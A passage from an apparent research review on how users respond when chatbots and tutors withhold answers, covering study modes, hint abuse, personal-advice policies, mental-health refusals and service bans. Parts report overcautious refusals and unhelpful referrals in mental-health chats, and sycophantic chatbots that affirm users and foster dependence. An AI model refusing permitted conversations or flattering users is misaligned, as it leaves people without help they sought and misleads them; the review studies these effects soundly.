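However, the students had little choice, because a teacher and a staff member watched the room to make sure that nobody opened another website. The experiment therefore can't show how many students would have left for a chatbot that gave answers. The hint tutor also had the teachers' correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, which the ordinary chatbot lacked. Students may have cooperated with the hint tutor partly because its help was better, so their much higher practice scores don't show that people prefer hints.

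The students misjudged the effects. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

### Clicking through to the last hint

The hint tutor could reveal the next step to a student who was stuck and give more information to one who kept struggling. A patient student could therefore collect much of a solution without working it out. Students did the same with tutoring programs long before chatbots.

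The Cognitive Tutors, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1980s and 1990s, offered a series of hints for each step of a problem. The first hints were general, and the last practically stated the answer. In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger reported that students often clicked through the early hints too fast to have read them. Researchers call this hint abuse, and they use "gaming the system" to cover both hint abuse and rapid guessing.

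In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues observed school classes using such a tutor to measure how gaming relates to learning. The more often students gamed, the lower they scored on a later test (r = −.38, or about 14% of the variation in scores). This correlation was about as strong as the one between prior knowledge and scores. Students who gamed often also scored lower than students with similar prior knowledge who never did. Gaming may not have caused the low scores, though, because students who find a lesson hard may both game more and learn less. Later research by Benjamin Shih and colleagues suggested that some students learn from the last hint by treating it as a worked example and stopping to think about it.

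Hint abuse makes it harder to tell whether someone is complying. A student who clicks "next hint" four times in three seconds is using a feature the program offers, and a simple count of hint requests would make that student look eager to learn. A chatbot user can similarly answer reflective questions with "don't know" or "the first one" until the chatbot gives a recommendation.

### Study modes and their off switches

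Chatbot companies now offer hint-giving tutors to the public. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a setting in which ChatGPT uses questions, hints and quizzes "instead of providing answers outright". The setting gives extra instructions to the same model that otherwise answers directly. Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning, as *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) notes, and Anthropic's Claude has a Learning Mode.

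Study mode keeps guiding students who ask it for the answer, but Education Week (2025) pointed out at the launch that they could switch it off. A user on a computer can still do this by deleting the word "Study" from the message box, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. Parents can now schedule "study hours", during which a teenager's new conversations start in study mode, and some universities and schools can require it for everyone. Study hours don't affect conversations that are already open. Neither restriction applies to Projects or to GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT, or prevents a student from opening a different chatbot.

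OpenAI's main publications on learning don't report how many students keep study mode on, which would be the most useful figure here. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) counts more than 460 million messages a week about schoolwork in the United States at the busiest times of the school year, but doesn't say how many came from study mode. OpenAI acknowledges there that its analysis can't yet distinguish productive practice from looking for quick answers.

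OpenAI also tested study mode in a trial with more than 300 college students, described in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026). Students who had access to study mode scored about 15% higher on a microeconomics exam than students who used Google and YouTube without AI. In neuroscience, the groups' scores did not differ reliably. Some students used study mode much less than others during the 40-minute sessions, but OpenAI does not say how much less, or what they did instead. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether students would have preferred it to study mode.

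### What people choose when the answer is available

In an experiment on fractions, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave one group of online participants an AI assistant that had the solution to every problem and could offer hints or answers. Of the 308 people in that group, 61% said they used it mainly to get answers, 27% for hints or clarifications, and 12% not at all. They had little reason to choose hints, since their pay did not depend on correct answers and they had no course to pass. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of college students in science and technology that found a more even split, with 54% using AI to support their own reasoning and 46% using it as a shortcut to answers.

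Liu and colleagues then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of them and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group that never had an assistant (77% and 7%). People chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may come from the people themselves rather than from how they used it, although the groups had done about equally well on a test at the start.

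In an earlier experiment of the same kind, people who lost the AI assistant skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% of people who had never had it. In the larger experiment the gap was only 3 points and could be due to chance. Reactance theory predicts that withdrawing an answer provokes people more than never giving it. Liu and colleagues explain the disengagement differently, arguing that quick answers teach people to expect them and leave them less willing to struggle. If Liu and colleagues are right, people who have had months of direct answers from a chatbot will be less patient when it starts to ask questions.

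### Students who left for another chatbot

*Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often students switch to other tools when a tutor withholds the solution. In the study, 132 students in an introductory programming course had a week to complete three tasks with an AI assistant, and they could also use other tools. All four versions of the assistant refused to write complete code. Two gave short, direct explanations, and two replied only with questions. One version of each kind had access to the problem and the student's code, while the other received only what the student typed.

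| Assistant | Helped me complete the tasks (1 to 5) | Messages per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, sees the code | 4.27 | 4.1 |
| Explanations, doesn't see the code | 4.16 | 4.7 |
| Questions, sees the code | 3.53 | 5.1 |
| Questions, doesn't see the code | 4.12 | 11.1 |

Twenty students (15%) said they had also used another chatbot. The share was highest among those whose assistant saw their code but only asked questions (7 of 30, compared with 13 of 102 in the other three groups combined), but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance. When asked why they had used another chatbot, 17 of the 20 mentioned inadequate guidance. Four said that the assistant went in circles, and one of them complained that it kept answering questions with more questions.

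The true share of students who switched may be higher. The researchers left out students who had never used the assigned assistant, some of whom may have gone straight to another chatbot. Students also reported their own switching, and they might have worried about admitting it in a course. Still, most students stayed with an assistant that withheld the code, even though an ordinary chatbot would have written it in seconds. They may have stayed mainly because they earned extra credit for taking part and had been told to use the assistant, rather than out of loyalty to it.

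Students found the question-asking assistant less helpful when it could see their code, although seeing the code should have made it more useful. Perhaps they could tell from its questions that it had already found the bug. Questions have an obvious purpose when the assistant knows nothing about the problem, but they can look like unwillingness to help once it has plainly seen the mistake. Some people may see a doctor who withholds an opinion the same way. Eastwood and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the better-informed assistant may have asked worse questions.

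University teachers who designed their own AI tools had better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned classes to use such tools immediately or a term later. Most of the teachers required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer, and many of the tools asked Socratic questions, which lead students to work out the point themselves. Exam scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to roughly the 62nd percentile.

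Course ratings and student engagement did not change reliably, although the data can't rule out a modest fall in either. One student praised a tool because it "doesn't give answers to my hw questions right away." But only 2% of the students who said what they valued mentioned help with critical thinking, while 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation. Because the classes combined many kinds of AI tool, it is impossible to tell how much withholding answers contributed to the higher scores, or whether students only tolerated this for the sake of the practice questions. Some teachers also saw uneven use, and one said some students used the tool a lot while the rest "used it once".

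### An assistant that would not decide

Unlike a job decision, maths and programming problems have right answers. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) had 270 secondary-school students consider a more open question: how a community should respond to worsening climate impacts, given the costs and what is fair to different people. One group of 90 worked with an AI assistant that asked Socratic questions, pressed for evidence and raised objections, but would not make the decision. A second group did the same investigation with printed questions and help from a teacher, and a third had ordinary lessons.

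Before and after, students filled in worksheets on seven steps of making a decision, such as comparing the options and planning how to monitor the result. Scores could range from 7 to 28:

| Group | Before | After | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 12.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Printed questions | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

The assistant therefore improved scores by about 1.4 points more than printed questions did. The study compared two ways of asking questions and had no group whose assistant gave a verdict, so it can't show whether withholding one helps. The assistant also prompted students about stakeholders, alternatives and criteria, which the worksheets then tested, so students may have learned what a good worksheet contains as much as how to decide.

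The results call for caution because no student's rating fell on any measure. Each student received seven ratings before and seven after, which makes 1,890 comparisons, and some scores on a four-level scale normally drop even when people are improving. The scorers may have known which worksheets came second and expected them to be better. Gousopoulos also assigned whole classes to the conditions, so differences between classes or teachers could explain part of the result.

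No student met the study's threshold for relying too much on the AI, but an assistant that makes no decision gives students less to rely on. Gousopoulos restricted its use to supervised sessions to keep outside use from affecting the results. This rule also kept students from pasting the scenario into an ordinary chatbot during the lesson and asking what the community should do. Like the Turkish experiment, the study shows that students will work with an AI that withholds an answer when they can't easily get one elsewhere.

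### Whether an adult would accept the same treatment

A student who asks for a solution usually also wants to pass an exam or learn to solve such problems alone, and a hint can help with that more than the solution would. Brehm expected less reactance when something else meets the same need, so a student who wants to learn should resent a hint less than one who only wants to finish the homework. Someone who must answer an employer by Friday needs a decision. Being asked "Which would you regret more?" may help them reach one, but they have no later exam to practice for.

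Students can also agree in advance to a tutor that withholds the solution. A student who turns on study mode has asked for questions instead of answers and can switch back at any time, so they lose no freedom. If a school locks the setting, students can't choose direct answers within that app, and they might react more like an adult whose chatbot unexpectedly declines to give advice. Nobody seems to have compared students who chose such a mode with students who had it imposed on them.

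A tutor's withholding also ends once students learn that their answer is correct. The Turkish hint tutor told students when they were right, and the programming students could run their code and see it pass. A user who concludes "I think I'd regret staying" gets no such confirmation and may reasonably ask whether the chatbot agrees.

Accepting the reason for withholding an answer is probably not enough to make people comply. The Turkish students knew that an exam would follow in the same session, but most of those with the ordinary chatbot still asked it for answers. People may want to learn and still take the solution when they can get it in one message, much as Nahar and colleagues' participants approved of refusals in general but disliked the ones they received. Most of the programming students stayed with an assistant that withheld the code, but those who left mainly complained that its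 guidance was poor. Students may be more patient with a tutor that has a good reason for withholding the solution, but only until they find that its questions don't help.

Some adults do have a reason to accept questions instead of an answer. A new manager who asks which of two candidates to hire will face the same kind of choice again and may want to get better at it. Several of the investors in Reicherts and colleagues' experiment liked making their own decisions. A chatbot could ask, "Do you want my opinion, or help working it out?" That would give the user the same choice as the study-mode switch, but it only works if the chatbot will give an opinion to users who want one.

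The idea that purpose matters is inferred from studies that differ in many other ways. To test it, researchers could have a chatbot ask adults facing a real decision the same reflective questions, and explain to half of them what the questions are for. Everyone would also have access to a second chatbot that gives direct answers. If people comply because they accept the purpose of the questions, fewer of those who heard the explanation should turn to the second chatbot, and the difference should be largest among people who expect to face a similar decision again.

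## Personal and emotional advice without a verdict

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI announced in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons without giving an answer. The company summed this up as "guiding—not deciding". The user therefore gets reflective questions and a partial answer. Unlike a solution withheld by a maths tutor, the right answer to a question about leaving a partner can't be checked later.

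OpenAI did not explain in detail why ChatGPT shouldn't answer, though it had recently withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable. It also wrote that it cares whether people leave "having done what you came for". A user who came for a verdict would leave without it, unless they really wanted to make up their own mind.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, now addresses the same issue in more general terms. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves. But OpenAI describes a different value, faithfulness to human intent, as the foundation. Someone who has agonised over a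 relationship for months could appeal to that value when asking for an outside opinion.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

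The 2025 announcement contains no data on how users responded to the change. The best other evidence is indirect and comes from research on what people ask chatbots to decide.

### Requests that hand over a judgement

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how often people ask language models to settle personal questions that have no right answer, which they call using the model as an oracle. They distinguish four things a person may want. For each, the person can hand the judgement to the model or keep it. Applied to the job question, the requests might look like this:

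| What the person wants | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
| To understand themselves or someone else | Interpreter: "Why am I so scared of moving?" | Contextualizer: "What makes people scared of moving?" |
| To judge right and wrong | Evaluator: "Is it selfish to leave my parents behind?" | Deliberator: "How might different people see leaving one's parents behind?" |
| To choose what to do | Decision-maker: "Should I take the job?" | Strategist: "How could I go about deciding?" |
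| To write something | Ghost-writer: "Write an email turning the job down." | Editor: "Make my email to the employer more polite." |

A chatbot that lists pros and cons fully answers a user who wants a strategist but withholds the answer from one who wants it to make the decision. OpenAI's policy is therefore worse for users if requests for a decision are common.

Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort messages into these categories, and its labels matched those of human annotators on more than 70% of a test sample. They applied it to public chat logs and to 140,834 messages from 52 people who donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories, going back to December 2022. Among the donors' personal questions, the share that asked for an oracle rose steadily until August 2026 (r = .80 between time and share). Decision-maker and interpreter requests became more common, while strategist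 requests became rarer. In public ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024, interpreter and evaluator requests also became more common.

The early figures for the donors are unreliable because the first three-month period contains only 82 messages from three people, while the last contains 23,714 from all 52. Oracle requests rose from 7.3% to 13.0% of all messages, including those about code or facts, but chance could explain the rise.

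Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the role they most often asked AI to play. Together they ranked decision-maker fourth, although it was the most common role in their messages. After seeing a report on their habits, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought the amount was about right. When asked how an AI should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between being told what to do and getting help with their own thinking, 22 leaned toward help with their thinking, and only 6 leaned toward being told what to do.

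People approve of an AI that holds back, but then ask it to decide. The report may have influenced the donors' answers by labelling the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". One donor linked asking for verdicts to stress and big decisions, and said that in ordinary times they preferred to work things out alone. If that is typical, people ask for verdicts most when they find it hardest to accept not getting one.

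People also ask a chatbot for verdicts more often than they would ask a person. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 520 people discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to accept a job offer. All of them talked to an AI, but only about half knew it. The others thought they were talking to another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages in the first group and 11.1% in the second. The groups hardly differed in their first messages, so the gap developed during the conversation, and the AI playing a human may have invited fewer such requests.

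Participants who made at least one oracle request changed their minds by 1.16 points, compared with 0.89 for those who made none. The first group may have been more undecided to begin with. Even so, a chatbot that gives no verdict loses the most influence over these people.

### Signs of a response to OpenAI's change

The donated messages allow a rough check on whether people stopped asking for verdicts after August 2025. Cheng and colleagues tracked messages from September 2024 to August 2026 and found that the odds of a decision-maker request rose by about 35% a year in messages about work and learning, but did not change reliably in messages about relationships.

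This would fit with users having learned that a chatbot won't tell them whether to break up, but the analysis doesn't test that explanation, because it combines ChatGPT with Claude and doesn't compare the months before and after the announcement. Evaluator requests about relationships also kept rising, by about 31% a year, so people were still seeking judgements. The answer to a question like "Was he wrong to read my messages?" may give a user most of what they need to decide about the relationship.

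It is also unclear how much ChatGPT holds back. When Cheng and colleagues tested seven models on the same personal prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most likely to give an interpretation, a decision or a ready-made text. The prompts included many requests that OpenAI's policy doesn't cover, such as emails and fitness plans, so the result doesn't show how the model responds to questions about a break-up.

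### Making models less like oracles

Cheng and colleagues tested two ways to reduce how often a model gives a verdict. The first was to state the user's goal in the prompt. Stating that the user wanted to figure the matter out themselves reduced verdicts, and stating that the user wanted a fast answer increased them. When the researchers had each model infer the goal, the three commercial models classified users as wanting a fast answer in 49% to 58% of cases, while four smaller open models did so in at most 8%.

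The second method was to train the open models on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the response that left the judgement to the user marked as the better one. This reduced verdicts about as much as the added line did, and the trained models asked more clarifying questions. A reward model gave lower scores to responses that left more of the judgement to the user, so ordinary training would tend to undo the change. Reward models also gave low scores to partial answers in Zheng and colleagues' refusal study.

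Human judges minded much less. In a test with 198 people, each judge read ten prompts, each with a response from the original model and one from the retrained model. Judges who picked the response they preferred chose the retrained model 46% of the time, while those who imagined wanting to reason for themselves chose it 53% of the time. Both differences from 50% are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small.

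This penalty is much smaller than the penalties for doctors who made no recommendation in Kassirer and colleagues' experiments and for ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena. A response that withholds a verdict seems to lose little goodwill if it still contains something useful. However, the judges were reading other people's questions and had no decision of their own to make. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether users would accept less oracular responses.

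### Three weeks of agreement, neutrality or challenge

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment in which participants talked repeatedly to one of three versions of a chatbot, or to none. The sycophantic version affirmed whatever the user thought. The neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and the challenging one questioned the user's views and argued against them. Because participants had repeated conversations, the experiment comes closer to showing what happens when a chatbot keeps giving unwelcome responses, which single ratings can't show.

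Participants with a chatbot had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose from a list of situations in which they had done or were considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The neutral version comes closest to a chatbot that withholds its verdict. The challenging version gave its opinion, but it told users something they probably didn't want to hear, so it is the nearest available test of unwelcome responses over time.

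By the end, people with the sycophantic version were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. People with the neutral version more clearly preferred friends and family. The researchers report this result as the difference between the two preferences, so people may have become more inclined to ask the AI, less inclined to ask friends and family, or both. The main results give no separate figure for the challenging version. The group without a chatbot did not answer the weekly question, so the experiment can't show whether any of the three versions made people less likely to turn to friends than they would have been without AI.

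After each conversation, users of the challenging version felt less understood than users of the sycophantic version, found the conversation less helpful, felt less good and were less inclined to act on the advice. They were also less certain of their views. Dropout rates did not differ reliably across the three versions, and 84.3% of participants overall completed all twelve conversations. Participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so many may have kept using a chatbot they would otherwise have quit.

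Being contradicted did not discourage people from asking for verdicts either. Cheng and colleagues re-examined the messages from this experiment and found that oracle requests made up 5.5% of messages to the challenging version, 5.4% to the sycophantic one and 4.4% to the neutral one. People talking to the challenging version increasingly asked it to judge what was right or appropriate. Someone who has just heard a case against ending a friendship, for example, may want to know whether they are being unfair.

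Users of the neutral version pressed least for a verdict, although reactance theory would predict that people who never get one press harder. The difference is only about one message in a hundred, though, and those users may have had less to react to. Oracle requests tended to increase over the three weeks with all three versions, but chance could explain the trend for the neutral and challenging ones.

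In another experiment in the same paper, 500 people had a short conversation with each version and picked the one they most wanted to continue. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. The test statistic implies that the other two got 25% and 20%, so at least a fifth of people chose the version that challenged them. These people were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic version to say that their choice gave the most objective advice. People who chose the sycophantic version mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

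An AI's agreement also seems to reduce people's wish to talk to anyone else. In another experiment, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough than people who talked to a neutral one. They also expected that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand would take more effort. Both effects were small, but they suggest that users have slightly more reason to take the question to someone who knows them when a chatbot withholds its approval.

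### Refusals in conversations about mental health

Participants in these experiments could always continue the conversation. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied what happens when a chatbot breaks off or redirects a conversation about someone's mental health. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Thirteen of the users surveyed had experienced a refusal.

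In the survey, both groups read descriptions of refusals and rated their effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64. The two groups combined expected the effects over weeks or months (4.07) to be better than those on the same day (3.49). These samples are small, and the long-term ratings are guesses. Tang and colleagues also took the descriptions mainly from news reports and online posts, where people tend to describe bad experiences.

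From the interviews, Tang and colleagues identified five stages of a refusal:

1. **Expectations.** The person forms an idea of what the chatbot will do. One user had come to see ChatGPT as a friend after reading articles and hearing acquaintances praise it.
2. **The trigger.** The chatbot treats a message as risky, sometimes wrongly. One user remarked that a single drink now made them tired and got the response that the chatbot couldn't give medical advice.
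3. **The wording.** The chatbot declines openly or changes the subject. Some users felt blamed by open refusals, but one preferred them because they were at least easy to recognise.
4. **The referral.** The chatbot suggests a doctor, a hotline or something like a walk outside.
5. **The aftermath.** The person decides what to do about the original problem and about the chatbot.

The first stage fits Brehm's claim that people can lose only a freedom they believe they have. The user who saw ChatGPT as a friend was angry when it refused to discuss something, and objected, "You're not supposed to limit our conversation." Someone who saw it as a search engine might not have minded. The angry user also felt sad, as if losing a friend, which reactance theory doesn't explain.

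### Being sent to a hotline

How users reacted to a referral depended largely on whether they could use it. The user who had been angry lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, and later decided that ChatGPT had been right to recommend getting help. Another distrusted 988, the American crisis line, because its staff had once checked the user's location. In some emergencies staff can trace callers and send the police, which gives people who only want to talk a reason not to call.

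Obvious advice can also offend. The user who had mentioned the drink felt "infantilized" on being told to see a doctor, because people already know that doctors exist. A disabled user found suggestions to take a walk or enjoy nature worse than useless. Mazis's detergent buyers directed their resentment at the replacement product, and users may resent a referral in the same way because it replaces the conversation they wanted.

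The professionals generally supported referrals anyway. One argued that nobody can predict how a person in crisis will take a chatbot's words, so the chatbot should defer to humans. But another said that giving only a phone number could make people feel that the AI was "hanging up on them". They suggested asking whether the user would rather call 988 or text a crisis line, since making the choice is a first step toward acting on it.

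Developers can't always leave the referral out. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The law still allows the chatbot to acknowledge what the user has said and keep talking.

The users interviewed reacted in different ways. The user near the crisis centre eventually accepted the advice. Another accepted that the response was meant to be safe but "still felt like nobody could help me." A third switched from ChatGPT to Gemini, which offered at least some guidance but less depth than they wanted. Six users are too few to show how common each reaction is. The study also doesn't report how many people rang a hotline after being referred to one, so it can't show whether such referrals work.

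### Arguments for and against withholding

One argument for withholding a verdict is that the chatbot knows too little. When a user asks whether to leave a partner, the chatbot has only one side of the story, from someone who may be furious when they write. A therapist can watch the person's face and ask what prompted the question. The chatbot could fill some of the gaps by asking clarifying questions. A friend usually hears only one side too, but may have known both people for years.

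The verdict may also be biased in the user's favour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) reports that models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than other people did.

In that paper's experiments, people who discussed a real conflict with an affirming AI became more certain that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship and more eager to keep using the AI. This is a strong reason not to trust a chatbot's opinion on a quarrel, but a weaker reason for the chatbot to give no opinion, because a developer who can train a model to be neutral might also train it to give honest verdicts.

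The third argument is about dependence. Cheng and colleagues' donors asked for more decisions over the years without noticing, and it's hard for people to break a habit they don't notice. The researchers also worry that if millions of people defer to the same few models, the companies behind those models gain influence over how people live. Cheng and colleagues don't measure any of these harms, and fewer than half of the donors wanted to use AI less.

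The main argument against withholding a direct answer is that it can feel like rejection when a person is least able to bear it. One professional thought that someone already hopeless or depressed would conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". A therapist who upsets a client can repair the relationship at the next session, but a chatbot usually doesn't try to. The professionals who warned of this still preferred referrals in a crisis because they thought bad advice would be worse.

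Many people also have nobody better to ask. Users in the interviews had turned to chatbots because therapy was expensive or they feared being judged. The disabled user said that losing ChatGPT would make them lonelier and would not lead to a fuller social life. For such people, a suggestion to talk to a friend or a professional may not help. But having no better adviser doesn't make the chatbot's verdict any sounder.

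Withholding a verdict can also do harm. A list of pros and cons can be enough for a user torn between two decent options. But if the user says that their partner hits them, a balanced list treats the violence as one consideration among several, and telling them plainly that they deserve to be safe would serve them better. Kassirer and colleagues' raffle experiment suggested that the people who struggle most with a decision also most resent not getting a recommendation. They can take the question to a more obliging chatbot, which might give the same verdict the first one would have given.

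The two sets of arguments mostly concern different responses. Partial knowledge, bias and dependence are reasons not to tell someone to leave a partner, but they don't justify refusing to talk about the partner, which is what hurt the users in Tang and colleagues' interviews. In the three-week experiment, the neutral chatbot gave no verdict but kept the conversation going. Its users stayed with it and felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed. However, they were paid volunteers discussing everyday dilemmas, and a person in distress might still take a neutral response as a rejection.

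Both users and professionals in the interviews wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation becomes personal. One professional compared this to telling new patients when a therapist must break confidentiality. Another wanted something like a medicine label that lists signs the tool has started to do harm.

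## Where people go when a source is closed to them

Most of the experiments so far didn't let participants take their question to another source. But governments and companies have sometimes closed a popular online service to a whole population, and researchers can compare the people who lost access with similar people elsewhere who kept it.

### Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 8,200 developers in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. On the first two working days of the ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release new software. This effect then disappeared,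 and there was no effect among developers who listed no organisation.

That figure came from one rare event in one group of users, and a larger analysis has since replaced it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison, and measured output more broadly over four working days before and after the ban. Italians' overall output did not change reliably, although their daily chance of resolving a reported problem fell by roughly a third. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two days. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with faulty code or distracting them. Today's models write much better code, so a ban now might have the opposite effect.

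Many Italians seem to have looked for a way around the ban. Google scores search interest in a topic from 0 to 100, where 100 is its peak for the period. On the first working day of the ban, searches for tools that get around blocks were 52 points higher than searches in other EU countries would predict, and over the week they averaged 21 points higher. The number of people using one such tool also grew by about 9%, though use of a closely related one hardly changed. The searches declined within days, which Kreitmeir and Raschky take as a sign that people had succeeded, though some may equally have given up.

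Developers could also have switched to Claude, Bard or GitHub's own coding assistant, which all stayed available. Neither version of the study measures how many did. Public GitHub records would miss most developers who asked a colleague instead. In *Beyond Code* (2025), which compares Italy with France and Portugal, users averaged only 0.01 discussions a week on GitHub.

### Websites that obeyed a law and websites that ignored it

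American laws on adult websites offer a better test of whether people move to a less careful provider. Since January 2023, 25 states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked access in nearly all of these states, while its competitor XVideos stayed open without checking anyone's age.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, measured the response through Google searches. They used a synthetic control, an artificial comparison group built from states without such a law so that its searches match those of the affected states before the law began. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. Over the first three months, searches changed as follows:

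| Search | Change |
|---|---|
| Pornhub (obeyed the laws) | −51% |
| XVideos (ignored them) | +48% |
| Tools for getting around blocks | +24% |
| "Porn" | +4% |

The first two figures are percentages of different starting levels, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left one site went to the other. Search data also can't follow individuals, but they do show how quickly people adapt. The preprint *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the shift between the two sites persisted, whereas more than half of the extra searches for circumvention tools came in the first month, perhaps because people who had found a working tool had no reason to search for it again.

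To find out how much use actually moved, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, analysed browsing records from about 550,000 devices whose owners had agreed to tracking. About half of the time people spent on the 25 most popular adult sites was already going to sites that ignored the laws. The time they had been spending on the restricted sites divided like this in the second month:

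| What happened to the time | Share |
|---|---|
| Continued on the restricted sites | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 21% |
| No longer spent on these sites | 21% |

About as many people substituted another source as disengaged, and far more persisted with the original one. Hardly anyone could comply, because Pornhub offered no age check in most of these states. Time spent on XVideos rose by about a third. Searches for it rose more, perhaps because new visitors search for the site while regular visitors open it directly.

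When users shifted their time to other sites, nearly all of it went to the two biggest sites that ignored the laws. Brown and colleagues also tracked more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no meaningful shift toward them. If chatbot users behave similarly, someone who leaves a cautious chatbot will probably try another famous one before seeking out an obscure model with no safeguards. They would choose it because they had heard of it, though it might also be less careful.

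These are shares of viewing hours, so heavy users count for more than occasional ones. The tracking missed private browsing, and 87% of the devices were desktop computers, although most visits to such sites come from phones. Among adults facing the same restriction, those aged 18 to 24 gave up less of their viewing than those aged 25 to 44.

### Instagram users in China

People who get around a restriction to reach one thing may go on to reach others. China suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, sampled posts that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, or 53% of the earlier level. Scaling up this result suggests that between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram. The estimate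 is rough, partly because a user who only posted less often would look like someone who had left.

People who kept using Instagram could now also reach websites that China had blocked for years. The paper found that new Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, according to a research summary by Lantern. Visits to blocked political pages on Wikipedia also increased, and some of the new Twitter users followed activists and discussed the protests. Most had not shown much interest in politics before. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect, because people who only wanted to keep using Instagram also gained access to other blocked sites.

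The researchers attribute users' staying on Instagram after the block to habit more than anger. Users whose posts had received more likes and comments were more likely to stay, and the block attracted no new users. Reactance theory predicts more interest in a forbidden service, as happened with the censored speeches. Some users may still have been angry, but anger isn't needed to explain their behaviour.

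A chatbot that withholds one answer could have a similar side effect. Suppose the user who wanted a verdict on the job gets one from a second chatbot and keeps the app. A month later they ask it whether to stop taking a medicine, a question the first chatbot might have handled with more care. The first chatbot's developer avoided giving a doubtful opinion about the job but lost the chance to give a good warning about the medicine. The effect should be weaker for someone who already uses several chatbots, because switching gives them no new access. Hobbs and Roberts likewise expect weaker gateway effects when people can easily replace what they lost.

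People do not always use an alternative source when they have access to one. In a field experiment in China, Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that free access to the uncensored internet did not by itself lead people to read politically sensitive information. Temporary encouragement did, and they kept reading it afterwards. Similarly, people who have a second chatbot on their phone may not use it until the first one withholds something they badly want.

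### What users find when they try another chatbot

There is much less evidence on how often people switch after an AI withholds an answer. In Eastwood and colleagues' programming course, 15% of students reported using another chatbot, and one of the six mental health users whom Tang and colleagues interviewed moved from ChatGPT to Gemini. Chat logs can't provide the missing evidence, because they don't record what people ask elsewhere.

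Tests of chatbots show what a user might gain by switching to another one. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots in 150 conversations each. Every conversation opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. If the chatbot recommended outside help, the next message declined it, and the researchers counted how many times the chatbot would repeat the recommendation before giving up.

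The chatbots varied widely in how long they insisted. Companies' flagship models appeared at both ends of the range, so a user couldn't have predicted the response from how advanced the model was. The four Claude models were among those that stopped soonest, as were models from the Chinese DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families. OpenAI's models changed considerably between versions, so even people who stay with one company may find that an update changes how long their chatbot insists.

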